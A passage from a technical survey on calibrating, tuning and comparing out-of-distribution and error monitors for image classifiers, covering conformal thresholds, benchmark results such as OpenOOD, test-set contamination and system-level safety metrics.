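Costs can be hard to state, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot, an example from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). An engineer can instead set a maximum error rate for accepted predictions and accept as many predictions as that limit allows. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy still ranks inputs by their expected loss, so only the way of finding the threshold changes.

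Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm runs a binary search over the confidence scores of a labelled sample. At each candidate threshold, it counts the accepted predictions $n$ and the errors among them $k$. It then solves the following equation for $b$, an upper bound on the true error rate:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a sample with $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta'$. The algorithm sets $\delta'$ to the total risk of failure $\delta$ divided by the number of search steps, because each step is another chance of failure.

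They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.5%, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and $\delta = 0.001$:

| Maximum error rate | Test images accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Stricter limits require much more data. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, showing with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 6,900 accepted predictions with no errors.

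*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a similar procedure that scans the thresholds and computes a bound for each. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) analyses a simpler one, which takes the lowest confidence threshold that meets the target. All these guarantees limit the errors that get through, but only if run-time inputs follow the same distribution as the labelled sample.

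### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns the 95% rule into a guarantee about false alarms. The engineer sets aside $N$ good inputs, computes their suspicion scores and takes the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the allowed false-alarm rate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this formula to set an OOD threshold. With 999 scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 950th smallest score.

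If a new good input comes from the same source as the 999, and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. The monitor rejects it only if its rank is 951 or higher, which happens with probability 50/1,000.

An equivalent method computes a p-value for each new input:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}|}{N + 1}$$

The monitor rejects the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$. For example, if 49 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.05, and the monitor rejects the input if $\alpha$ is at least 0.05.

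The conformal threshold is almost the same as the ordinary 95% quantile for large samples, but the correction matters for small ones. With 19 scores, the threshold is the largest score. With fewer than 19, the monitor must accept every input to keep the 5% guarantee.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the engineer calibrates the monitor in summer and snow later changes the scores, the condition fails and the false-alarm rate can be much higher than 5%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the rate can also depart from its target if the monitor adds inputs it receives in operation to its reference data and scores later inputs against them.

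The guarantee also does not limit how many errors the monitor misses. A monitor that gave every input a random score would satisfy it while catching only 5% of the errors.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The actual rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution, as Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. Its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points with 999 calibration scores and 2.2 points with 99. Novello and colleagues checked this on 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the actual rates varied around the 10% target as predicted.

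A stricter threshold can keep the false-alarm rate below the target with high probability, as in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025). To have 90% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, an engineer with 999 scores would set the threshold at the 959th smallest instead of the 950th. This calculation assumes the engineer chose the target beforehand. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) provides a bound that holds for every threshold at once, so the engineer can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

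### Which data to tune on

Dang and colleagues tested how much the choice of tuning data matters. They built 24 monitors to reject wrong predictions, one for each combination of three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), two networks and four scores. The scores were the highest softmax probability, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and a box monitor.

Each monitor faced nine threats, one at a time: three datasets of new classes, three changes of appearance (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold on four kinds of tuning data:

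- **ID:** ordinary images only.
- **ID+T:** ordinary images and examples of the target threat, the one used in the test.
- **ID+O:** ordinary images and the eight other threats.
- **ID+T+O:** ordinary images and all nine threats.

The test set always contained ordinary images and examples of the target threat that were not in the tuning data.

They first searched for the threshold with the highest plain F1, but in 116 of 864 runs that threshold rejected every test input. The tuning sets with many threats contained far more errors than correct predictions, so rejecting everything gave a high F1. They then tried the g-mean and balanced F1, which is F1 computed after duplicating examples of the rarer kind until errors and correct predictions are roughly equal in number. Balanced F1 usually caught more errors, while the g-mean accepted more correct predictions.

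Tuning on the target threat (ID+T) worked best. Tuning on other threats instead (ID+O) gave worse results. Tuning on both (ID+T+O) did no better than ID+O, probably because too few of the examples came from the target threat.

Without examples of the target threat, ID+O beat ID when both were tuned on balanced F1, but ID beat ID+O when both were tuned on the g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared ID tuned on the g-mean with ID+O tuned on balanced F1. ID had better g-means on the test sets, and the F1 scores did not differ significantly. They recommend tuning on ordinary images with the g-mean when the threat is unknown. This still requires labelled errors, but the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images are enough.

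The example from the start of this section shows how much the thresholds can differ. The classifier is a CIFAR-10 network under the fast gradient sign attack, and the AUROC is 85% in every row.

| Tuning data and metric | Errors caught | Correct predictions accepted | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, balanced F1 | 97% | 55% | 0.73 |
| ID+T, balanced F1 | 91% | 68% | 0.79 |
| ID+O, balanced F1 | 94% | 65% | 0.78 |
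| ID, g-mean | 91% | 68% | 0.79 |
| ID+T, g-mean | 88% | 71% | 0.79 |
| ID+O, g-mean | 61% | 84% | 0.72 |

Dang and colleagues picked this case because the strategies differed more than usual. They attribute the result in the last row to the variety of the other threats, some of which produced unusual images that the classifier still got right. These images raised the threshold.

The 95% rule did worse than the g-mean search on both F1 and the g-mean, whatever data was used for tuning, but better on precision and specificity. These results do not settle which threshold a deployed system should use, because the test sets contained many wrong predictions. The best g-mean threshold in the table catches 88% of errors and accepts 71% of correct predictions. If only 5% of predictions were wrong and these rates stayed the same, the monitor would reject almost a third of all predictions, and only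 14% of those rejected would be wrong. Where errors are rare and rejections are disruptive, the 95% rule may be the better choice.

### Limits of the experiment and a later test

These experiments used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and DenseNets and ResNets with weights from 2018. The networks' accuracy ranged from 73% to 93%. The statistical tests show which strategy wins more consistently, but not how large its advantage is.

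Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) later covered larger images in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, but they tuned the settings inside five scores instead of the threshold. These settings included ReAct's clipping limit and the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour score, and the networks were trained on CIFAR and ImageNet. They found that the ranking of the scores could change with the OOD dataset used for tuning, which fits the results of Dang and colleagues.

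Their alternative uses only the classifier's training data:

1. Remove some randomly chosen classes and train a copy of the network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as unfamiliar and measure how well the score detects them.
3. Repeat this with other random choices and keep the settings that work best on average.
4. Use these settings with the original network.

The benefit was clearest for scores with several settings. PLF, for example, reshapes the activations with a seven-parameter function. On a CIFAR-100 network that received handwritten digits, its AUROC was 52% after tuning on random noise and 79% after tuning on removed classes. For scores with a single setting, no tuning method was consistently best.

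The method leaves the deployed classifier unchanged, but it required 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10. Removed classes also resemble only new objects from the same source, not other threats such as blur or a faulty sensor.

### Tuning for several threats at once

An engineer who knows which threats to expect can use Monitizer, a tool by Azeem and colleagues, to tune a monitor for all of them. The engineer chooses the threats and a minimum acceptance rate for familiar images. The tool then looks for good settings by random search, grid search or following the gradient of the objective. It measures each candidate on validation images separate from the test images.

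For two threats, the objective is a weighted sum of the detection rates, for example

$$w \cdot \text{rate}_{\text{A}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{rate}_{\text{B}} \quad \text{with at least 70\% of familiar images accepted}$$

Monitizer repeats the search with different weights and plots the results as a Pareto curve, which shows how much detection of one threat falls as detection of the other rises. In a test with the energy score on a digit classifier, the search found the same balance for every weighting except the one that ignored one of the threats. Making a threshold stricter can only raise both detection rates, so adjusting the threshold alone involves little trade-off between them. The weights matter more for monitors with several settings.

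Azeem and colleagues also tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 pictures on a digit classifier, using random search and the same 70% minimum:

| Monitor | Ordinary digits accepted | CIFAR-10 pictures rejected | Noisy digits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 71% | 99% | 29% |
| ODIN | 83% | 2% | 19% |
| Box | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Energy | 97% | 17% | 8% |

The Gaussian monitor was tuned to detect CIFAR-10 pictures and detected nearly all of them, but it rejected noisy digits no more often than ordinary ones.

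The table doesn't compare the monitors fairly, because they accept different shares of ordinary digits. Random search left the energy monitor accepting 97% of them, far above the minimum. With a stricter threshold, it would have rejected more inputs of every kind, including CIFAR-10 pictures. When the threshold is a monitor's only setting, the engineer can skip the search and choose the strictest threshold that still meets the minimum.

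### A threshold for each class

A single threshold can give very different false-alarm rates for different classes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 correct predictions are for a common traffic sign and 100 are for a rare one. If the monitor rejects 3% of the predictions for the common sign and 23% of those for the rare one, its overall false-alarm rate is 5%.

Separate thresholds for each predicted class can correct this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes them to correct for errors in the estimated probabilities. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) learns a threshold for each class without asking the user to set a penalty for rejection.

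The disadvantage of setting a separate threshold for each class is that each one is based on less data. If an engineer divides 4,300 calibration images evenly among 43 traffic signs, each class has 100. With a conformal threshold and a 5% target, the false-alarm rate then varies by about 2 percentage points from class to class by chance. Classes with fewer than 19 images cannot have a useful threshold of their own at this target, so the engineer has to group them or use the common threshold.

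### When the test threat leaks into the tuning

A test overstates a monitor's performance if the engineer used the test data to choose the threshold or any other setting. Splitting the data into a tuning half and a test half keeps the engineer from fitting the monitor to individual test images. But if both halves contain the same threat, the test still measures performance only on a threat the engineer knew in advance. Dang and colleagues point out that many studies tune their monitors this way, which amounts to the ID+T strategy.

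The same problem can affect benchmarks. OpenOOD, a widely used collection of OOD tests, tunes scores for ImageNet on part of the OpenImage-O dataset and also uses OpenImage-O as a test set. The results on that dataset therefore show how well a score detects the kind of unfamiliar image it was tuned on.

The engineer can estimate performance on an unforeseen threat by leaving one threat out, choosing the score, its settings and the threshold with the remaining data, and then testing on the omitted threat. Repeating this for each threat shows how much the results vary. If a safety analysis has identified a specific threat, tuning on it is legitimate and usually worthwhile, but the resulting figures apply only to that threat.

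## Comparing monitors

Published results for the same monitor vary with the classifier, the unfamiliar images, the threshold and even the hardware. Benchmarks can help an engineer decide which monitors to try, but the final comparison has to use the classifier the system will run.

### Steps of a fair comparison

1. Use the same classifier weights for every monitor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested a ResNet-50 whose training included AugMix, a method that blends distorted copies of each picture. With this network, the AUROC of ASH on near OOD images rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, while that of softmax rose only from 76.0% to 77.5%. Testing the two scores on different networks would mix up the effect of the monitor with the effect of the training.
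2. Keep the data for building, tuning and testing apart. A random split is not always enough. Dario and colleagues assigned whole runways to either the training or the validation set, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would put near-copies in both.
3. Test several threats and report each one separately.
4. Include two simple baselines: the highest softmax probability and random rejection.
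5. Report AUROC together with the misses and false alarms at one threshold. All monitors should accept the same share of good inputs at that threshold.
6. Estimate the uncertainty. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ images, the tool by Azeem and colleagues reports a 95% interval of $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. A detection rate of 80% on 1,000 images is therefore uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points.
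7. Measure time and memory on the hardware that the system will use.

### Near and far tests in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. OpenOOD v1.5 offers four fixed tests instead. The familiar data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K or 200 of those classes. The CIFAR-10 test works as follows:

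1. Train a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images, and repeat this three times.
2. Set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. Use them to choose the settings of each score.
3. Test the scores on the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 images and on unfamiliar images from classes that do not occur in the tuning data.
4. Average the AUROC over the near OOD sets (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) and, separately, over the far OOD sets (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes).

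The ImageNet-1K test uses a pretrained ResNet-50 and a single run. Because the 1,000 classes are so varied, judging which unfamiliar images resemble the training data is hard, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well existing monitors detected them. "Near" results are lower on ImageNet partly because the harder datasets were put in that group.

The table gives AUROCs in percent for some of the post-hoc scores:

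| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
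| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

The ranking of post-hoc methods on near-OOD images nearly reverses between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. ASH came 16th of 20 methods on CIFAR-10 and first of 19 on ImageNet-1K, while nearest neighbours came first on CIFAR-10 and 15th on ImageNet-1K.

Averaging near and far results can hide differences between monitors. On ImageNet-1K, softmax and nearest neighbours both average 80.6%, but softmax is 5 points better on near images and 5 points worse on far ones. Of the two, softmax is the better choice for an engineer who expects new classes to look like the known ones.

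Some differences in the table are also too small to matter. Across the three CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation of the far OOD result was 0.4 points for softmax, 1.4 for ReAct and 2.6 for ASH. The ImageNet-1K figures come from one network, so they don't show how much the results would change with another training run.

### Newer results and transformers

The OpenOOD v1.5 figures date from 2023, and the table covers only convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers. ASH and ReAct did much worse on these than on the ResNet-50, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better.

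In 2026, Yang and colleagues compared their own score, CORE, with others on five networks, two of them transformers. The table summarises their results over all five networks, in percent. ComboOOD adds the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores.

| Score | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC on any network | Average miss rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 79.2 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
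| Maximum logit | 81.0 | 77.2 | 66.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.7 | 44.8 | 75.6 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 83.6 | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| ReAct | 82.2 | 75.9 | 60.7 |
| ASH | 66.4 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| ComboOOD | 80.5 | 71.2 | 58.7 |
| CORE | 84.9 | 80.8 | 59.2 |

The best monitor depends on the measure. CORE has the highest average AUROC, ComboOOD has the lowest miss rate, and the normalised Mahalanobis distance has the best worst case, by 0.1 points. AUROC and miss rate can also rank monitors differently on a single network. On the ViT, CORE had a higher AUROC than ReAct (84.3% against 81.8%), but at 95% acceptance it missed more of the unfamiliar images (61.8% against 57.7%). This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

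ReAct beat softmax on both transformers here, although Zhang and colleagues saw its performance deteriorate on theirs. The two groups used different weights and a different size of Swin transformer, so neither result supports a general claim about transformers.

Comparing monitors on the same amount of data can still be unfair, because a monitor's score can depend on what that amount is. On the Swin transformer, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 83.6% with 1% of the training images, 71.4% with 10% and 85.9% with all of them. Testing with only the 10% sample would underrate the method. An engineer can avoid this by testing each monitor with the amount of data it will have in operation and retuning it for that amount.

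For a new classifier, these results suggest starting with softmax, the maximum logit, the normalised Mahalanobis distance and CORE, and adding ReAct if its clipping limit can be tuned. ASH and nearest neighbours are also worth testing, but good results on one network are weak evidence that they will work well on another.

### Accepting familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

In standard OOD tests, the images of known classes are all ordinary. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds altered or newly collected images of these classes, which a monitor should also accept. The added images come from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-R, which has changes of style, and ImageNet-V2, which is a newly collected set of ImageNet pictures.

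Most scores lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near OOD images. Softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far images. GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, fell from 73.0% to 62.7% on near images, ending above softmax. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many monitors respond to a change of appearance as if it were a new class. They consider this a fault because a person would still call a blurred dog a dog.

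Whether it is a fault depends on the monitor's target. The classifier was only 54% accurate on the familiar images, all of which this test counts as acceptable. An OMS monitor should reject the misclassified ones, but doing so lowers its full-spectrum AUROC, which may explain part of the fall for softmax. If the target is errors, an engineer can keep the same images but label each one by whether the prediction was right.

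### Test sets that contain the wrong images

An OOD test set is contaminated if some of its images show classes the classifier was trained on. If dogs are one of those classes, a monitor is right to accept a picture of a dog, but the acceptance counts as a miss.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $c$ of the "unfamiliar" images shows known classes and the monitor scores them like any other familiar image. It then separates them from the familiar test images with an AUROC of 50%, and the measured AUROC is

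$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A_{\text{true}} + 0.5\,c$$

With $c = 20\%$, a perfect monitor scores 90%. Its measured miss rate at 95% acceptance is 19%, because it accepts 95% of the contaminating images.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, removed 2,502 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet test images because they belonged to CIFAR-100 classes. With this contamination left in, even a perfect monitor would have scored only about 87.5%.

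If all monitors perform equally well on the contaminating images, contamination shrinks the differences between them but keeps their order. It can reverse the order if one monitor reacts to style. Suppose monitor A has an AUROC of 95% on truly new classes and 50% on the contaminating images. Monitor B has 90% on new classes and 80% on the contaminating images, which it detects by style alone because they come from another source. With 30% contamination, the measured AUROC is 81.5% for A and 87% for B, although B is worse at detecting new classes.

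Some older out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for ImageNet contain images of known classes. Two hand-checked datasets address this problem. NINCO has 5,879 individually selected images, and OpenOOD v1.5 uses it as one of its two near-OOD sets. ImageNet-OOD is also designed to match the style of ImageNet photographs, so that only the classes are new.

A test set can also be biased without containing known classes:

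- The makers of ImageNet-O chose images that fooled the softmax score of a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues leave it out because this puts softmax at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues include it in their comparison of CORE. On their Swin transformer, ComboOOD scored 96.5% on ImageNet-O and energy 82.8%, while on SSB-hard, another near OOD set, energy led with 79.1% against 70.7%.
- Resizing left visible artefacts in one version of LSUN, a collection of scenes, so a monitor can recognise the artefacts instead of the content. Yang and colleagues also used a resized LSUN, on which ComboOOD reached 99.0% with a CIFAR-100 network. Leaving out this one dataset cuts ComboOOD's lead over CORE on that network from 5.6 points to 4.6.

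### Three monitors at fixed thresholds

OpenOOD mainly reports AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues tested monitors that had to accept or reject each image. They made 79 test sets by combining ordinary images with novel classes, noise, changes of appearance, sensor failures and adversarial changes. They tested ALOOC, which uses the image, a box monitor, which uses the activations, and ODIN, which uses the output. They chose all settings without using OOD images.

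These are some of the Matthews correlations, where 0 is no better than chance:

| Familiar images | Threat | ALOOC | Box monitor | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | Belgian traffic signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German traffic signs | Fast gradient sign attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
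| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign attack | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

ODIN had the best average rank over all 79 sets, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the three monitors.

Ferreira and colleagues also measured how each monitor affected a system that receives only ordinary images. On German traffic signs, the Matthews correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.64 with boxes, 0.51 with ALOOC and 0.50 with ODIN. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The traffic-sign classifier made so few errors that even a good monitor could improve the results only slightly, while false alarms could make them much worse.

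The benchmark is good evidence that a carelessly set monitor can make a system worse. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, for several reasons:

- The classifier was a small LeNet, and its features may separate familiar and unfamiliar images less well than those of a larger network.
- With the average training error as its threshold, ALOOC rejected 50% to 63% of the familiar images in the three novelty tests. A threshold that accepts 95% of held-out familiar images would also have required no OOD data.
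- The box monitor first compressed the activations to two dimensions, so it is not the same monitor as one that checks every neuron.
- ODIN's threshold was the lowest confidence on any training image. It should therefore accept nearly all new images of the same kind, yet ODIN rejected 99% of the ordinary traffic signs in the test with Belgian signs. Such a gap suggests that something differed between the training and test runs.

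Some of the ODIN figures are also inconsistent. For German signs with CIFAR-10 as the novelty, the published recall is 0.98 and the false-alarm rate is 1.0. At these rates, ODIN rejects a smaller share of bad inputs than of good ones, so its Matthews correlation must be negative, but the published value is 0.07. The precision figures imply that unfamiliar images made up about 80% of the test for ALOOC and the box monitor, but only 17% for ODIN. If so, the three monitors were not tested on the same mix of images.

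### Scores that may have the wrong sign

Azeem and colleagues compared 19 scores on a network that reads handwritten digits. Part of their AUROC table, in percent, looks like this:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Energy | Maximum logit | Entropy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 61 | 65 | 35 | 37 | 89 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 56 | 21 | 79 | 47 | 0 |
| House numbers | 89 | 91 | 9 | 10 | 63 |
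| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 82 | 82 | 18 | 18 | 84 |

The energy and maximum-logit columns add up to 100 in each of these rows. In the full table, they add up to 100 in 11 of the 12 rows and to 99 in the other, which rounding can explain. The two scores should have nearly the same AUROC, because they differ by at most 2.3 on a ten-class network. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 82% into 18%, so most likely one of the two scores, probably the maximum logit, had the wrong sign in the calculation.

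Entropy shows a similar pattern. Its AUROC and softmax's add up to between 98 and 104 in every row, and the two scores normally rank inputs similarly.

The Gaussian monitor's results are a further clue. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 pictures is 6%, but in the tuning experiment by Azeem and colleagues it rejected 99% of these pictures and accepted 71% of ordinary digits. Any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.99 × 0.71 = 70%. The tuned monitor had different settings, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

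These are inferences from the numbers, and Azeem and colleagues do not report a reversed score. If the inferences are right, some of the disagreement between monitors in the table is an artefact. The general finding that results depend on the threat does not rest on those columns alone. GradNorm reached 89% on noisy digits and 0% on inverted ones, so reversing its score would not make it good at both.

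An AUROC far below 50% may mean that the score's sign is flipped. It can also be a correct result, since inverted digits, for example, may well produce larger logits than ordinary ones. But if the AUROC is close to zero on several kinds of unfamiliar data, the sign is worth checking.

The table omits the box monitor because it has no single threshold to vary, so one set of boxes gives only one point on the ROC plot. Enlarging the boxes step by step gives more points, but the resulting curve depends on the number of clusters, so the monitor has no unique AUROC. Joining the single point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot gives an area of (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, which is 85% for a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Comparing this area with the AUROC of a graded score would be unfair, because the graded score's curve can pass through the same point and rise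 above the straight lines elsewhere. A fairer method is to set the graded score's threshold to give the same 10% false-alarm rate and compare recall.

### Comparing time and memory

Software can affect timings more than the method does. Ferreira and colleagues ran each monitor with a different programming library. The LeNet classifier took 0.7 milliseconds per image in ODIN's library, 2.1 in the box monitor's and 7.0 in ALOOC's. The monitors took 25, 53 and 222 milliseconds respectively, so part of ALOOC's apparent slowness may come from its library.

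Zhang and colleagues timed the scores on batches of 200 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50. Softmax, the maximum logit and ReAct added almost no time, while ASH and nearest neighbours were among the methods that could take orders of magnitude longer. Sun, Ming and colleagues had measured a much smaller delay for nearest neighbours, about 3 milliseconds on top of 7. The search method and the batch size both affect these times. A car receives images one after another, so the time for a single image matters more than the time for a batch.

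Hardware can change a monitor's decisions. Azeem and colleagues ran two versions of the Mahalanobis distance on a GPU and on a CPU. On KMNIST, changing the processor lowered the AUROC from 98% to 53% for one version and from 97% to 50% for the other. The activations differed by at most a millionth, but the library function that estimates the covariance matrix amplified this to differences of up to 10,000. An engineer should therefore compute the monitor's statistics once, save them, and repeat the accuracy test on the target hardware.

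### Measuring safety instead of detection

Recall gives every error the same weight. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier makes ten errors. It reads a stop sign as "speed limit 30" twice, with a hazard of 1 each time, and reads "30" as "20" eight times, with a hazard of 0.1 each time. A monitor that catches only the two stop-sign errors has a recall of 20% but removes 71% of the hazard, while one that catches only the other eight has a recall of 80% but removes 29%.

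Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics that can take this into account. The engineer first defines two returns for each prediction. The safety return $R^S$ is high if what follows is safe, and the mission return $R^M$ is high if the system makes progress with its task. With $f$ for the classifier alone, $(f,m)$ for the classifier with its monitor and $f^*$ for a classifier that is always right, the metrics are averages over the test inputs:

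$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Safety gain} &= \text{mean}\big(R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big) \\
\text{Residual hazard} &= \text{mean}\big(R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big) \\
\text{Availability cost} &= \text{mean}\big(R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the classifier without a monitor.

In the simplest version, a wrong prediction that is accepted has a safety return of 0, a correct prediction that is rejected has a mission return of 0, and all other returns are 1. The three metrics are then the shares of all predictions that are wrong and rejected, wrong and accepted, and correct and rejected, as in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues.

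Guerin and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network and test images with altered lighting. They compared a monitor that reads the classifier's features with one that reads the features of an autoencoder:

| Monitor reads | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |

The second monitor removed more than twice as much hazard as the first, but it also rejected about half of all images. About 32% of all predictions were wrong, so if predictions were rejected at random, about 32% of the rejected ones would be errors. The actual share was 0.074/(0.074 + 0.154) = 32% for the first monitor and 38% for the second, so the first was no better than random rejection and the second was only slightly better.

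The three metrics become more informative when the returns describe what the whole system does. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians and ran the same scene 53 times with different image faults. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if a detected object appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They evaluated it first frame by frame and then by its effect on the drive:

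| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when evaluated on individual frames, with little downside. Over whole drives, it prevented half of the accidents but cut driving time by 80%. The accident rates correspond to eight accidents without the monitor and four with it, so the estimate of the benefit is rough.

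The car lost so much driving time because the drive was long. The monitor raised an alarm on about a quarter of all frames, and a single alarm stopped the car permanently. If alarms were independent from frame to frame, the car would stop after about four of its 220 frames. A less drastic reaction, such as slowing down until several frames in a row look normal, would reduce the lost driving time with the same monitor.

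The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes this kind of test, which replays the same scenarios with and without the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three metrics to evaluate a monitor built from fuzzy rules. The quality of the results depends on the returns and the scenarios, and Guerin and colleagues warn that the results hold only for one classifier in one set of operating conditions.

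False alarms can also reduce safety. In a third experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to find an emergency landing site in aerial photographs, and a monitor checked each candidate site. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. Counting only the unsafe sites that the monitor caught gave a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. Scoring the place where the drone landed gave a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212, because rejecting a safe site sometimes made the drone land somewhere more dangerous.

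## Inputs that the monitored signals cannot tell apart

An unfamiliar image can produce the same features as a familiar one, in which case no score or threshold on those features can tell the two apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that such overlaps arise because training rewards a network only for separating its own classes. A network trained to tell cars from trucks can ignore fur, which neither has, so its features for a dog may resemble those for a truck.

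The amount of overlap limits every possible monitor. Let $P$ be the distribution of the features over inputs that the monitor should accept, and $Q$ the distribution over inputs that it should reject. Then

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.6, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 65% of the bad inputs. Each stage of a network computes its output from the stage before, so the distance can shrink from one stage to the next but never grow. Two images with identical penultimate features have identical logits, even if their pixels are completely different.

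### What the classifier did not need to learn

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a plot of the two main directions of feature space, the dogs lay almost entirely among the cats. A LeNet trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it gave to real trucks. This failure, in which unfamiliar inputs land close to familiar ones, differs from the extreme confidence that ReLU networks can reach far from the training data. People can also create such overlaps deliberately by altering an image until its features or logits resemble those of a familiar one.

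Networks with two or three classes are an extreme case, since they need few features. Li and colleagues therefore also examined two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features, then tested it on held-out features. They call this classifier an oracle because a deployed monitor has no labelled examples of the unfamiliar images it will receive. The oracle still could not clearly separate the two groups on hard test sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains only new classes in the style of ImageNet.

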